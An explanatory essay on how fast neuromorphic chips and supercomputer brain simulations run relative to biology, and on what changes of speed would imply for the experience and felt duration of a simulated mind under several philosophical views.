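# Running brain-like hardware faster or slower than a brain, and the timescale of experience

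## What it means to run a brain faster or slower

Neuroscientists study brain tissue partly by modelling it with equations that describe how each nerve cell's voltage changes and how its signals affect other cells. A computer can solve these equations step by step, or electronic circuits can follow them with their own voltages. Either kind of model can run through the same activity in a small fraction of the time it takes in a living brain, or take thousands of times as long. This raises the question of how a change of speed would affect such a system's experience, if it had any.

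Three machines could run the same minute of modelled brain activity, in which the modelled person hears a car horn and turns her head. The first machine takes 60 milliseconds, the second takes one minute, and the third takes 40 hours. All three go through the same events in the same order and receive the same recorded input, which each machine plays back at its own speed.

Both extremes come from real machines. The circuits of the BrainScaleS-2 chip imitate neurons 1,000 times faster than biology, according to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware* (2022). At the slow end, RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) describes a Japanese supercomputer that took 40 minutes to simulate each second of network activity. Those machines ran different networks, but a single model has covered a good part of the range. *Constructive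 community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) follows a model of the roughly 100,000 neurons under a square millimetre of cortex. When the model appeared in 2014, each modelled second took several minutes to run. Later machines ran it at natural speed, and then at twenty times natural speed. In practice, "the same activity" means that the statistics of the firing agree, so three runs identical down to the last event are a modest idealisation.

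No one has shown that any existing chip or simulation has experience. The network on the K computer, which RIKEN put at 1% of the network in a human brain, had random connections, and its makers built it to test their software. Seth points out in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that researchers do not agree on what would be minimally sufficient for consciousness, so no one can settle the question by checking a system against a list of requirements. The three runs are therefore test cases for theories of consciousness. A theory ought to imply some answer about each run, and a strange answer counts against it.

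### The speed-up factor and uniform rescaling

The speed-up factor is the amount of model time that a run covers, divided by the wall-clock time it takes (wall-clock time being what an ordinary clock in the room shows):

$$s = \frac{T_{\text{model}}}{T_{\text{wall}}}$$

The three runs have factors of 1,000, 1 and 1/2,400. A factor of 1 is biological real time, the rate at which the same events happen in a living brain. Simulation papers often give the reciprocal, called the "real-time factor", so a lower number means a faster run. Senk and colleagues warn that in computing, "speedup" can also mean how much faster a job finishes when processors share the work than when it runs serially.

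A speed-up factor $s$ is the ratio of a run's total model time to its total clock time, so it doesn't specify how the time is spread within the run. Uniform rescaling is stricter because it multiplies every duration in the system by the same number. An event at model time $t$ then happens at $t/s$ on the clock, and the ratio between any two intervals stays the same. Suppose a cell's signal reaches one neighbour after 10 milliseconds and another after 50. Those delays become 10 and 50 microseconds in the 60-millisecond run, and 24 seconds and two minutes in the 40-hour run, but the longer delay is still five times the shorter one.

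Real simulators do not always rescale time uniformly. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) distinguishes true real time, where the machine processes every spike (a neuron's brief electrical pulse) within its time step, from mean real time, where only the total time is right. The cortical model's activity rises and falls in waves, so some steps contain far more spikes than others. A machine could fall behind on the busy steps, catch up on the quiet ones, and finish with a factor of exactly 1 even though its speed varied during the run. The discussion of the three runs assumes uniform rescaling.

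### Whether, what it is like, and how long

"Experience" here means what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples. Intelligence is a separate matter, since a machine could turn the modelled head towards the horn at any speed without experiencing anything.

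We can ask three questions about each run: whether there is any experience at all, what it is like, and how long it lasts. These are easy to confuse, but answering one does not settle the others. *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (2025), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, deals with the interweaving of computations on shared hardware and contains two cases that help distinguish the questions. Campero and colleagues quote both. In the first, a computation is paused for 1,000 years halfway through an experience. Whether the experience stretches across the gap or the subject feels nothing during it is a question about how long the experience lasts. In the second, the computer's clock ticks once in a millennium, so the computer sits motionless for centuries at a time. Whether its experience would come in pulses is a question about what the experience is like.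 Both questions assume that there is an experience.

*Welfare and Felt Duration* (Mogensen, 2025) also separates what an experience is like from how long it lasts, using a thought experiment. Probes record Simone's nervous system in molecular detail throughout her life, and after her death people use the recordings to simulate that life at various speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Mogensen grants, for the sake of argument, that every run contains the same experiences and feels the same from the inside. He still denies that the pains and pleasures in each run must add up to the same amount of good or harm for the person who has them, because the clock time they fill differs so much. His position is consistent even if it is wrong, so agreeing on what a run is like does not settle every question about its length.

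"How long" an experience lasts can mean several things. Its clock duration is the time a stopwatch would measure. Someone in pain for six minutes had six minutes of pain, even if she believes, then and afterwards, that it lasted no more than five. Mogensen uses this case to set aside judged duration, which is only a belief about elapsed time. Represented duration is the length of time the experience is about. Recalling a two-week holiday takes a few seconds but represents two weeks. Felt duration is how long an experience feels while it is happening. Mogensen repeats the report of a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour. The skid took a few seconds but seemed to last five minutes.

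Suppose the horn in the modelled minute sounds for two seconds. If hearing it lasts as long as the machine takes to run those two seconds, its clock duration is 2 milliseconds in the fast run and 80 minutes in the slow one. The judged duration is the same in all three cases, because the machine reproduces the processes that produce the judgment. Asked afterwards, the modelled person would answer "about two seconds" every time, so we could not learn from her answers how fast the machine ran or how long the blast felt.

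Represented duration seems equally safe to assign, since it appears to depend on content, and the content came from the same recording. Some philosophers would dispute this because they hold that an experience must itself have whatever temporal properties it represents, a principle that Mogensen calls controversial. If the principle applied to clock duration, an experience lasting 2 milliseconds or 80 minutes could not represent a two-second horn. Felt duration is the hardest to assign because theorists disagree about what it is.

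### Three things "slower" can mean

A brain and everything it interacts with can all slow to half speed together. One part of the brain can slow down while the rest keeps its normal speed. Or the whole brain can slow down while the world around it keeps its normal pace. People call all three "slower", so two people who disagree about a slowed mind may just be picturing different cases.

Slowing every process by the same factor is again uniform rescaling. If the surroundings slowed along with the brain, presumably nobody inside would notice. Mogensen makes a similar point about time itself, saying that if time passed more slowly, we would slow down with it.

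Slowing some processes and not others can change what a network does, as well as how fast it runs. Suppose a cell fires only when two signals reach it within 10 milliseconds of each other, and the signals take 5 and 12 milliseconds to arrive. They arrive 7 milliseconds apart, so the cell fires. If the travel times double but the cell stays the same, the gap becomes 14 milliseconds and the cell stays silent, which may change everything downstream. This applies to brains and to physical emulation, where a circuit's own voltages and currents follow the neuron equations. A program instead calculates the cell's response from model time, so the computer can take a second or a week over any step and still get the same result. Programs are therefore the clearest case for asking whether uneven timing matters in itself, apart from its effect on the sequence of events.

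In the last case, the system changes speed but the world does not. If the three machines are connected to robots and each robot is thrown a ball that is in the air for half a second, the machine at natural speed faces an ordinary catch. At a factor of 1,000, the flight takes more than eight minutes of model time, and the ball seems to hang in the air, if the machine experiences anything at all. At 1/2,400, the flight takes about a fifth of a millisecond of model time, too little for a neuron to complete one spike. Engineers already consider this when choosing speeds. Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021), in *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, want natural speed for robotics and faster running for studying learning and development, which take hours or days of biological time. *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020) describes an older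 chip system that typically runs 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than biology, and for which real-time links to sensors and robots were not a main goal.

### Four views of the three runs

Much of the disagreement about speed reflects a broader one between computational functionalism and biological naturalism. Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is enough for experience, whatever performs it. In the standard definition, which goes back to Alan Turing, a computation is a series of steps with no durations attached. Seth points out in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that a microsecond or a million years could pass between two steps and the computation would be the same. He considers this a reason to doubt functionalism, since brains are bound to continuous physical time. He favors a form of biological naturalism, the view that experience depends on properties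 of living systems beyond the computations they can be said to perform.

Four more specific views differ over which features of timing count.

The order-only view is that the sequence of states determines the experience, however long each state lasts. On this view, if any of the three runs has an experience, all three have the same one.

The proportion view is that the relative durations of events also matter, but their absolute durations do not. It implies the same conclusion about all three runs, because uniform rescaling doesn't change the proportions.

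According to the coupling view, experience, or the cognition it needs, depends on staying synchronized with a body and environment. A recording that doesn't respond to what the model does would not be enough at any speed. The one-minute run could qualify if it had a robot body in the ordinary world, but the other two would need bodies and surroundings matched to their speeds.

The absolute-rate view is that experience requires processes to run at or near certain physical speeds. If those are the speeds of living brains, only the one-minute run could have experience, however exactly the other two copy the sequence.

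The three runs can't distinguish the order-only view from the proportion view, but one of Shiller's cases can. A computer that ticks once a millennium, at perfectly regular intervals, has only been rescaled, so both views should treat it like any other run. A single 1,000-year pause in an otherwise normal run disrupts the proportions but preserves the order, so the two views can disagree about it.

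The divide between the order-only view and its alternatives does not exactly match the divide between functionalists and biological naturalists. Ritchie and Klein, in *Computing in the nick of time*, argue that for some tasks correct timing is part of what is being computed, so a late answer is wrong. Campero and colleagues think a functionalist could accept this, because it conflicts with the wording of some definitions of functionalism but keeps to the spirit of the view. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living things. Continuous change in physical time is one example. The BrainScaleS-1 circuits also have it, and they run at more than a thousand times the speed of a brain, so an argument that experience needs continuous time does not show that it needs a particular rate.

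Integrated information theory ties experience to the causal power that the parts of a physical system have over one another. It measures that power at the length of time step where it is greatest, called the system's temporal grain. Under the theory, what a system computes does not determine its experience. Campero and colleagues, for example, describe three small networks that implement the same function but have different amounts of integrated information. Some of the theory's proponents conclude that conventional digital computers cannot be conscious, whatever program they run. They would therefore deny that a brain simulation on such a computer is conscious in any of the three runs, including the one at natural speed.

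## Fast neural chips and slow brain simulators

A fast neural chip gets its speed from the electrical properties of its components, while the speed of a brain simulation on a supercomputer depends on how many cells and connections the machine has to simulate.

### Why an analog neuron runs fast

The membrane around a nerve cell stores electric charge, and the charge leaks away through channels in the membrane. A very simple model of a neuron describes this with one equation:

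$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -g(V - E) + I$$

Here $V$ is the voltage across the membrane and $I$ is the current from other cells. The capacitance $C$ is the charge needed to change the voltage by one unit. The conductance $g$ measures how easily charge leaks, and $E$ is the resting voltage towards which the leak pulls the cell. A capacitor with a resistor across it obeys the same equation, so an engineer can build this part of a neuron from a few electronic components.

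Suppose a steady current switches on when the voltage is $V_0$. The voltage then approaches a final value, $V_\infty = E + I/g$, along an exponential curve:

$$V(t) = V_\infty + (V_0 - V_\infty)\,e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C}{g}$$

The membrane time constant $\tau$ is the time the voltage takes to cover about 63% of the distance to its final value. After three time constants, the voltage has covered about 95%.

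A cell with a capacitance of 250 picofarads and a leak conductance of 25 nanosiemens has a time constant of 10 milliseconds. Shrinking the cell would not make it faster, because capacitance and leak conductance both fall in proportion to the area of the membrane. A chip designer can choose capacitance and conductance separately. A circuit with 2 picofarads and 200 nanosiemens (illustrative values) has a time constant of 10 microseconds, which is 1,000 times shorter than the cell's because the capacitance is 125 times smaller and the conductance is 8 times larger.

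Pehle, Billaudelle and colleagues (2022), in *The BrainScaleS-2 Accelerated Neuromorphic System With Hybrid Plasticity*, attribute their chip's thousandfold speed to the characteristic time constants of silicon circuits. A designer would need much larger capacitors or much weaker currents to slow these naturally fast circuits to the pace of a living cell.

The equation also shows what it takes for the fast circuit to copy the slow cell exactly. At a speed-up factor of $s$, model time $t$ falls at clock time $t' = t/s$. If the chip's voltage $\tilde V(t')$ is to equal $V(st')$ at every moment, it must change $s$ times as fast, and substituting this into the equation gives

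$$\frac{C}{s}\,\frac{d\tilde V}{dt'} = -g(\tilde V - E) + \tilde I$$

where $\tilde I(t') = I(st')$ is the same input played $s$ times faster. This is the original equation with a smaller capacitor. Multiplying $g$ and $I$ by $s$ and leaving $C$ alone would work equally well, and so would a mixture. In the example, the leak is 8 times stronger, so the input currents have to be 8 times stronger too. If they were not, the voltage would move only an eighth as far from rest, and a cell that ought to fire might stay silent.

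### The other times that have to shrink

A leaky membrane alone never fires. The BrainScaleS-2 circuits follow a fuller model, the adaptive exponential integrate-and-fire neuron, which Pehle and colleagues write as two equations. In the notation used so far they are

$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -g(V-E) + g\Delta_T\, e^{(V-V_T)/\Delta_T} - w + I$$

$$\tau_w\frac{dw}{dt} = a(V-E) - w$$

The exponential term becomes important as the voltage nears $V_T$ and produces the sharp upswing of a spike. $\Delta_T$ sets how steep the upswing is. The adaptation current $w$ builds up as the cell fires and makes further firing harder, and $a$ sets how strongly $w$ responds to the voltage. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the circuit sends a spike, increases $w$ by a fixed amount and holds the voltage at a reset value for a short refractory period.

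Every quantity measured in units of time has to shrink by the same factor as the membrane time constant. At a factor of 1,000, an adaptation constant of 100 milliseconds becomes 100 microseconds, and a refractory period or a delay between two cells of 2 milliseconds becomes 2 microseconds. The current that a spike delivers through a synapse (the contact between one neuron and the next) has to fade a thousand times faster. Rates have to rise by the same factor, so a cell that receives 8 spikes per second in the brain has to receive 8,000 per second on the chip. Thresholds and reset values are voltages and can stay the same.

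Learning adds more times that must be scaled. Many models include plasticity, in which synapses strengthen or weaken with use, and the change often depends on whether one cell fires shortly before or after another. If the time window for this is 20 milliseconds in the brain, it must be 20 microseconds on the chip. Any processor that calculates the new strengths has only one millisecond for each update if the learning rule updates them once per second of model time.

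A circuit may meet all but one of these requirements. In *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024) ran a cortical model at 10,000 times biological speed. The hardware could not reproduce the model's short synaptic time constants, so they had to lengthen them and run a slightly altered model. They made the same change in an ordinary computer simulation to compare the two.

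### The two BrainScaleS machines

That hardware was BrainScaleS-1, a Heidelberg University system built on a whole silicon wafer, 20 centimetres across, instead of the separate chips that wafers are normally cut into. It typically runs 10,000 times faster than biology, so one second of model activity takes a tenth of a millisecond. The wafer holds 384 chips, with up to about 200,000 neurons and 43 million synapses. A neuron can take input from as many as 14,000 synapses, but only if the user joins many neuron circuits into one, which leaves fewer neurons.

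A single chip of BrainScaleS-2, the successor to BrainScaleS, has 512 neuron circuits with 256 synapses each, for a total of 131,072 synapses. Pehle and colleagues describe the chip as a building block for larger systems.

Membrane voltages and synaptic currents in both machines are analog quantities that vary continuously. In Pehle and colleagues' words, "no differential equation gets solved" while the network runs. Spikes travel between neurons as digital signals. On BrainScaleS-2, each synapse stores its strength as a 6-bit number (64 levels) that sets the size of an analog current pulse. Analog sensors in the synapses track how closely the spikes on either side coincide, and two digital processors on the chip read those sensors and update the strengths. The machine physically emulates the neurons and synapses, with digital equipment for wiring, input and learning.

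Schmidt and colleagues used BrainScaleS-1 to run a reduced version of the square-millimetre cortical model, with 7,712 neurons and about 2.4 million synapses instead of roughly 77,000 and 300 million. The network completed more than a year of model time in 53 minutes and was still stable at the end. A simulator running at biological real time would have needed the full year. The network had no plasticity, so it could not learn anything during the run, but the result shows that an analog machine can reach model times that an ordinary simulation could not reach in any reasonable period.

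### What does not speed up with the neurons

Two neuron circuits built to the same design come out slightly different, which engineers call fixed-pattern noise. If two cells should have the same time constant but one has 10 microseconds and the other 11, changing the chip's overall speed can't correct the ratio between them. BrainScaleS-2 has 24 adjustable analog settings for each neuron, so users can calibrate away most of the difference.

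In a simple circuit of this kind, thermal noise makes the voltage jitter randomly by about $\sqrt{k_B T/C}$, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ is the temperature and $C$ is the capacitance. Cutting the capacitance 125-fold makes the jitter about 11 times larger. At 2 picofarads and room temperature, the jitter is still below 0.05 millivolts, so it need not obscure the signal, but it does not automatically stay in proportion to the signal.

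Circuit settings also drift in real time as the chip warms or ages. At a speedup factor of 1,000, a model minute takes 60 milliseconds, so a drift that takes an hour to matter will hardly affect it. But an hour at that speed covers about six weeks of model time, so the drift would fully affect a long study of learning.

Because the emulation on BrainScaleS-2 is a physical process, its dynamics can't be interrupted or exactly repeated, according to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic Hardware*. Shiller's case of a computation paused for 1,000 years is easy to imagine on a digital computer, which can store its state and resume, but this chip could not carry it out.

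Connections to the outside world are the biggest practical obstacle. If all 200,000 neurons on a BrainScaleS-1 wafer fire five times per model second, a speedup of 10,000 produces 10 billion spikes per second of real time. The wafer has 48 links to its control computers, each carrying a billion bits per second. That leaves fewer than five bits per spike, but identifying one neuron among 200,000 takes 18 bits. When Schmidt and colleagues studied networks with high firing rates, they read out only 30 neurons, spread over different chips on the wafer.

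Communication delays are longer when measured in model time on an accelerated chip. On BrainScaleS-2, sending a command to the chip and getting an answer takes at least about 100 microseconds, which is 100 milliseconds of model time. Reconfiguring the whole chip takes around 100 milliseconds, or about 100 seconds of model time. These delays are one reason to put processors on the chip itself, where they can also simulate a small environment for the network to act in.

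Preparation time can cancel the entire speed advantage in a short experiment. BrainScaleS-1 runs 10,000 times faster than a brain, so ten seconds of model time take one millisecond. But when Schmidt and colleagues included the time to change the inputs and reprogram the synapses, each experiment took about ten seconds, roughly the same as biological real time.

### How a digital simulator moves through time

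An ordinary computer stores each neuron's voltage as a number and advances all the numbers by a small step of model time, often 0.1 milliseconds. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, divide the work into four phases:

1. **Update.** Each processor advances its own neurons and notes which of them fired.
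2. **Collocate.** It packs those spikes into a message.
3. **Communicate.** The processors exchange their messages.
4. **Deliver.** Each processor looks up the synapses that every spike has to reach, and adds the strength of each synapse to a queue for the receiving neuron.

The queue has a slot for each coming time step, and the delay between the two cells determines which slot a spike goes into. In the model, no spike can reach another neuron sooner than the shortest delay in the network, so the processors can simulate that much model time separately and then exchange spikes. If a message between processors is late, the other processors wait for it, which slows the run, but the spike still arrives at the right model time.

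Delivery makes up much of the work. Each spike has to reach thousands of cells, so the number of synaptic events per model second is

$$N \times K \times \nu$$

where $N$ is the number of neurons, $K$ is the average number of outgoing synapses per neuron and $\nu$ is the average firing rate. In the square-millimetre model, Senk and colleagues count about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events in ten seconds. Each step of 0.1 milliseconds therefore contains about 25 spikes and 96,000 synaptic events. Doubling the number of neurons, or doubling how often they fire, doubles the events.

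The arithmetic for each event is trivial, but according to Schöfmann and colleagues, processors spend most of their time waiting for data because the synapse data for each spike is scattered through memory. Adding processors spreads the work but requires more communication between them. Their simulation ran 22.7 times faster than biology on four processors, but at best 15.6 times faster on eight.

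An analog chip avoids this problem because each synapse has its own circuit and all the circuits work at once. The chip runs at the same speed whether the network has ten neurons or as many as fit, and whether they are quiet or busy. But it cannot run a network too large for its hardware, whereas a digital simulator with enough memory can run a larger network more slowly.

SpiNNaker, a machine from the University of Manchester, simulates neurons digitally at a fixed pace. It uses many small, low-power processors, and its designers intended it to run in biological real time with steps of 1 millisecond. The square-millimetre model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and in 2018 SpiNNaker had to run it 20 times slower than real time. A year later, another group reached real time on the same type of chip by dividing the synaptic work differently among the processors. Most other simulators start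 each step as soon as the previous one ends, so a speed-up factor of 22.7 on such a machine is an average over the run.

### Speed and size records since 2013

The K computer's 2013 simulation set a record for size, with about 1.7 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. Most speed records come from the much smaller square-millimetre model, because so many groups have run it.

In 2018, the fastest simulations of that model still ran at about half the speed of biology. SpiNNaker reached real time in 2019, and a graphics processor ran the model about 1.4 times faster than biology in 2021. In 2022, a machine built from FPGAs, chips whose logic engineers can rewire after manufacture, ran it 4 times faster than biology. A different FPGA machine, neuroAIx, reached 20 times biological speed in 2023. Schöfmann and colleagues slightly exceeded that speed in 2026 with Graphcore processors, which are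 designed for machine learning and have fast memory in every core.

For studies of learning, neuroscientists would like simulations to run 100 times faster than biology. At that speed, a computer has one microsecond to compute each 0.1-millisecond step. Senk and colleagues point out that a single message takes 5 microseconds over an older supercomputer network and half a microsecond over a modern one. Graphics processors have a similar problem. One widely used program starts four jobs on the processor in every step, and starting each job takes at least 2.5 microseconds. This overhead alone limits the program to about ten times biological speed, however small the simulated network is.

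Larger models still run slower than real time. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues simulated 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses (*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, 2025). Each simulated second took about 15 seconds on 32 graphics processors, though this varied somewhat between runs because the network's activity fluctuates.

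Greater detail also slows a simulation down. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has 26 billion synapses, a number similar to the macaque model's. The macaque model treats each neuron as a single point, but the mouse simulation's roughly nine million neurons have branches, and the computer calculates the electrical signals along them. According to a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), each second of simulated time takes about 32 seconds to compute. The simulation used most of Fugaku's nearly 159,000 nodes, each of which is roughly one computer.

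The table shows how long an event that takes 100 milliseconds in a living brain would take on these machines.

| System and year | Model size | Speed-up factor | Clock time for a 100 ms event |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-1, reduced cortical model (2024) | 7,712 neurons, 2.4 million synapses | 10,000 | 10 microseconds |
| BrainScaleS-2, one chip (2022) | up to 512 neurons, 131,072 synapses | 1,000 | 100 microseconds |
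| Four Graphcore processors (2026) | 77,000 neurons, 300 million synapses | 22.7 | 4.4 milliseconds |
| neuroAIx (2023) | 77,000 neurons, 300 million synapses | 20 | 5 milliseconds |
| SpiNNaker (2019) | 77,000 neurons, 300 million synapses | 1 | 100 milliseconds |
| 32 graphics processors, macaque visual cortex (2025) | 4.1 million neurons, 24 billion synapses | 1/15 | 1.5 seconds |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million branched neurons, 26 billion synapses | about 1/32 | about 3.2 seconds |
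| K computer (2013) | 1.7 billion neurons, 10 trillion synapses | 1/2,400 | 4 minutes |

From top to bottom, the clock time grows by a factor of 24 million.

### How far the models are from a human brain

Simulations have already matched the human brain in number of neurons and synapses. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They also cite an earlier model, the Digital Brain, which had as many neurons and about half as many synapses. The main speed in their summary is 24 million billion arithmetic operations per second, which cannot be converted into a speed-up factor without knowing how many operations it takes to simulate one second of brain activity.

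Some reports of human-scale simulation describe plans rather than completed runs. According to Futurism's *Computer Brain*, researchers had already shown that the European supercomputer JUPITER could run a network the size of the human cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons. The figure matches an extrapolation by Golosio and colleagues. Their largest actual run had 230 million neurons, on 1,024 graphics processors of an Italian machine, and they used its memory use to estimate how large a network JUPITER could hold.

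Matching the number of neurons and synapses is much easier than matching the wiring. CerebroSim takes its large-scale connections from brain scans, which measure small blocks of tissue. The scans don't show individual neurons, and the patch of cortex in the square-millimetre model alone has some 77,000 of them, so the program has to fill in the individual synapses. To save memory, it can regenerate them by a fixed rule whenever a spike has to be delivered, instead of storing them. If learning changed a synapse, it would no longer match the rule, and the computer would have to store the difference.

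The usual test of accuracy compares firing statistics and would not detect missing detail of this kind. Senk and colleagues report that the measures of correlation in the square-millimetre model do not change even if every synapse of a given type has the same average strength. If the differences between individual synapses hold a person's memories, a simulation could pass the test without containing any of those memories.

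The models with the most faithful wiring are far smaller. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes a simulation of the whole fruit fly brain, with about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, based on a map of the connections in a real fly. The simulation treats each neuron as a simple point. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku has much more realistic neurons, but only about one ten-thousandth as many as a human brain, and it leaves out everything below the cortex.

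The fast analog machines are even further from simulating a human brain. Just to match its synapse count would take more than two million BrainScaleS-1 wafers or over 700 million BrainScaleS-2 chips. Their circuits also reproduce only a neuron's electrical behavior, not the chemistry inside the cell, some of which may be much harder to speed up than the charging of a capacitor.

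## The view that only the order and proportion of events matter

The case for thinking that speed makes no difference to experience starts from the definition of a computation.

### Steps without durations

In 1936 Turing described an idealised machine with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a table of rules. A typical rule is "in state 3, if the square contains a 1, change it to a 0, move one square left and go into state 7". The contents of the tape, the position of the head and the head's internal state make up a configuration, and the rules lead from each configuration to the next:

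$$c_0 \rightarrow c_1 \rightarrow c_2 \rightarrow \dots$$

The arrows give only the order of the configurations. We could assign a clock time $t_n$ to each configuration, and any choice of times would describe the same computation as long as each time is later than the one before. The main theorems about such machines also do not specify a speed. *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990) summarises them as showing that an ordinary computer with the right program, enough memory and enough time can compute any input-output function that follows rules.

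Computational functionalism holds that performing the right computation is enough for experience, so a fast run and a slow run of the same computation cannot differ in whether they have experience. A functionalist who thinks they do differ has to count timing as part of the computation, as Ritchie and Klein do for some tasks.

Functionalists also disagree about what has to be the same. Campero and colleagues distinguish a version based only on inputs and outputs from one based on the method in between. Bubble sort and merge sort, for example, produce the same sorted list but go through different intermediate states. Under the input-output version, that difference is irrelevant, and so is the order of the internal steps. The order-only view therefore belongs with the version based on method.

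Someone who holds this view should care whether causes come before their effects, but not about the order of events that have no influence on each other. For example, one simulator might update 77,000 neurons one after another within each 0.1-millisecond step, while another updates them all at once. Both produce the same results because the neurons cannot affect each other until a later step.

### Where order and proportion come apart

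Suppose the car horn sounds for two seconds of model time. The computer runs the first model second in a millisecond, but then other users take over most of its processors and the next model second takes an hour. Every state still occurs in the right order, so on the order-only view the modelled person hears an ordinary two-second horn. But the second half of the horn took 3.6 million times as long to run as the first, so the run does not preserve the relative durations that the proportion view requires.

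We can state the difference with a function $f$ that gives the clock time $t = f(\tau)$ at which the machine reaches model time $\tau$. The order-only view allows any $f$ that always increases. The proportion view allows only a straight line,

$$f(\tau) = \frac{\tau}{s} + t_0,$$

where $s$ is the speed-up factor and $t_0$ is the starting time, but the line can have any upward slope. The absolute-rate view restricts the slope as well.

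The modelled person would call this horn steady, because the program calculates her judgments from model time. A proportion theorist therefore has to claim that her experience was uneven in a way that nothing she thought or did could reveal. The proportion view may seem the more natural of the two, since a steady sound ought to come from a steady process. But it has to allow for small changes in the proportions, because almost every run on an ordinary computer slows down on the busy steps.

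### The inhabitants of a closed simulation

Salom (2020), in *The hard problem and the measurement problem*, presents one argument for the irrelevance of speed as a lemma: a computer that runs a closed simulation containing conscious agents can be arbitrarily slow. "Closed" means that nothing enters from outside once the simulation starts. If someone presses pause and then resume ten seconds later, Salom argues, the inhabitants will notice no gap. They would notice nothing unusual even if the machine took a thousand years over each simulated second. With its premises spelled out, the argument is:

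1. Nothing enters the simulation from outside after it starts.
2. The inhabitants can therefore measure time only by comparing events inside the simulation.
3. A change in the overall pace leaves all those comparisons the same.
4. So no inhabitant can detect the pace.
5. A change that no inhabitant can detect makes no difference to their experience.
6. So the pace makes no difference to their experience.

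Steps 2 to 4 are hard to fault for a program that calculates everything from model time. For the other steps, Salom relies on an earlier claim that two agents who behave alike, and describe their inner lives alike, must have the same level of experience. He argues that physicalists have no objective grounds for treating such agents differently. Proponents of integrated information theory think the causal structure of the hardware provides such grounds.

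The first premise is also more important than it looks. Salom grants that a computer controlling an android in the ordinary world would have to keep up with real time, or the android would not behave like a person. He removes this requirement by moving the android's surroundings into the computer, so they slow down with it. Playing the recorded horn at each machine's own speed likewise keeps the input matched to the machine in all three runs. The lemma does not apply to a slow machine that has to catch a ball thrown at normal speed.

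It does not settle how long the experience lasts, either. Salom also holds that an experience lasts as long as the physical process that produces it, so five minutes of brain activity produce five minutes of experience. If that is right, the 40-hour run produces an experience that lasts 40 hours, even though the person having it would say it lasted a minute.

### Slowing a mind by small steps

Another argument adapts a thought experiment in which electronic parts gradually replace a brain's neurons, each part responding to its inputs exactly as the original cell did. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (Özkural, 2018) gives two main positions on this case. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that experience would not change, while John Searle thought that it would gradually vanish. The philosopher David Chalmers argued against answers like Searle's. If experience faded gradually,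 a patient partway through would have only faint experience but would still sincerely describe bright colours and loud sounds. She would be wrong about nearly everything she was experiencing, even though her reasoning was perfectly sound.

Chalmers's argument concerns a change of material, but its structure carries over to a change of speed:

1. Suppose that the modelled minute comes with experience when it runs at biological real time.
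2. Slow the machine and its recorded input by 1%, and keep repeating this. After about 775 reductions, the speed-up factor is 1/2,400.
3. The modelled person's reports are the same at every stage.
4. If there is no experience at the end, it either stopped at one particular reduction or faded over many.
5. If it stopped suddenly, a 1% change in speed abolished all experience and altered nothing else in the run.
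6. If it faded, there was a stage at which she barely heard the horn but sincerely called it deafening, with nothing wrong with her reasoning.
7. Both are too implausible to accept, so the experience is still there at the end.

Chalmers also imagined a switch that flips a patient back and forth between a natural circuit and its replacement. The equivalent here is a machine that alternates between two speeds while the horn sounds. If speed affected what hearing the horn was like, her experience would keep changing, but she would never remark on it.

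Because the parts stay the same, this version avoids Rosa Cao's objection that an electronic part might be unable to do everything a neuron does. But an opponent can question both claims of implausibility. Sudden changes are common in nature; water, for example, freezes after a small drop in temperature. This is only a partial answer, because freezing changes how water behaves, whereas the end of experience would leave the modelled person's behaviour unchanged.

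A more serious problem is that the program guarantees the third premise. It calculates the same words at any speed, so the reports would be the same whether or not there was any experience behind them, and they can't be evidence that the experience has survived. The argument is left with how odd it would be for a clear-headed person to be so wrong about her own mind, and some people are willing to accept some of that oddness. Özkural thinks that a brain simulation would probably have experience, but with a different "texture" from the original brain's. It would still report no change, because it would recall its earlier life in the new texture and have no memory of the old one. He includes shorter communication delays among the physical differences that might matter.

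Özkural argues that because mental states are physical states, a significant physical change must bring a mental change. This does not follow, because a mental state could be identical to a physical pattern that a fast run and a slow run share, just as two maps of different sizes can have the same shape.

### Slowing everything

If every process in the universe slowed to half speed at midnight, hearts, clocks and light would all slow together, so every measurement would come out as before. Presumably nobody's experience would change. If only one brain and its inputs slowed, that brain would go through the same internal events as it would in the slowed universe. If its experience depends only on those events, the brain's experience should not change in this case either.

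But a slowed brain in an ordinary universe differs physically from a brain in a slowed universe. The second is defined as the duration of 9,192,631,770 oscillations of a particular radiation from caesium atoms, so a membrane time constant of 10 milliseconds spans about 92 million oscillations. It would still span 92 million if the whole universe slowed down, but if only the brain ran at 1/2,400 of natural speed, it would last 24 seconds, or about 221 billion oscillations.

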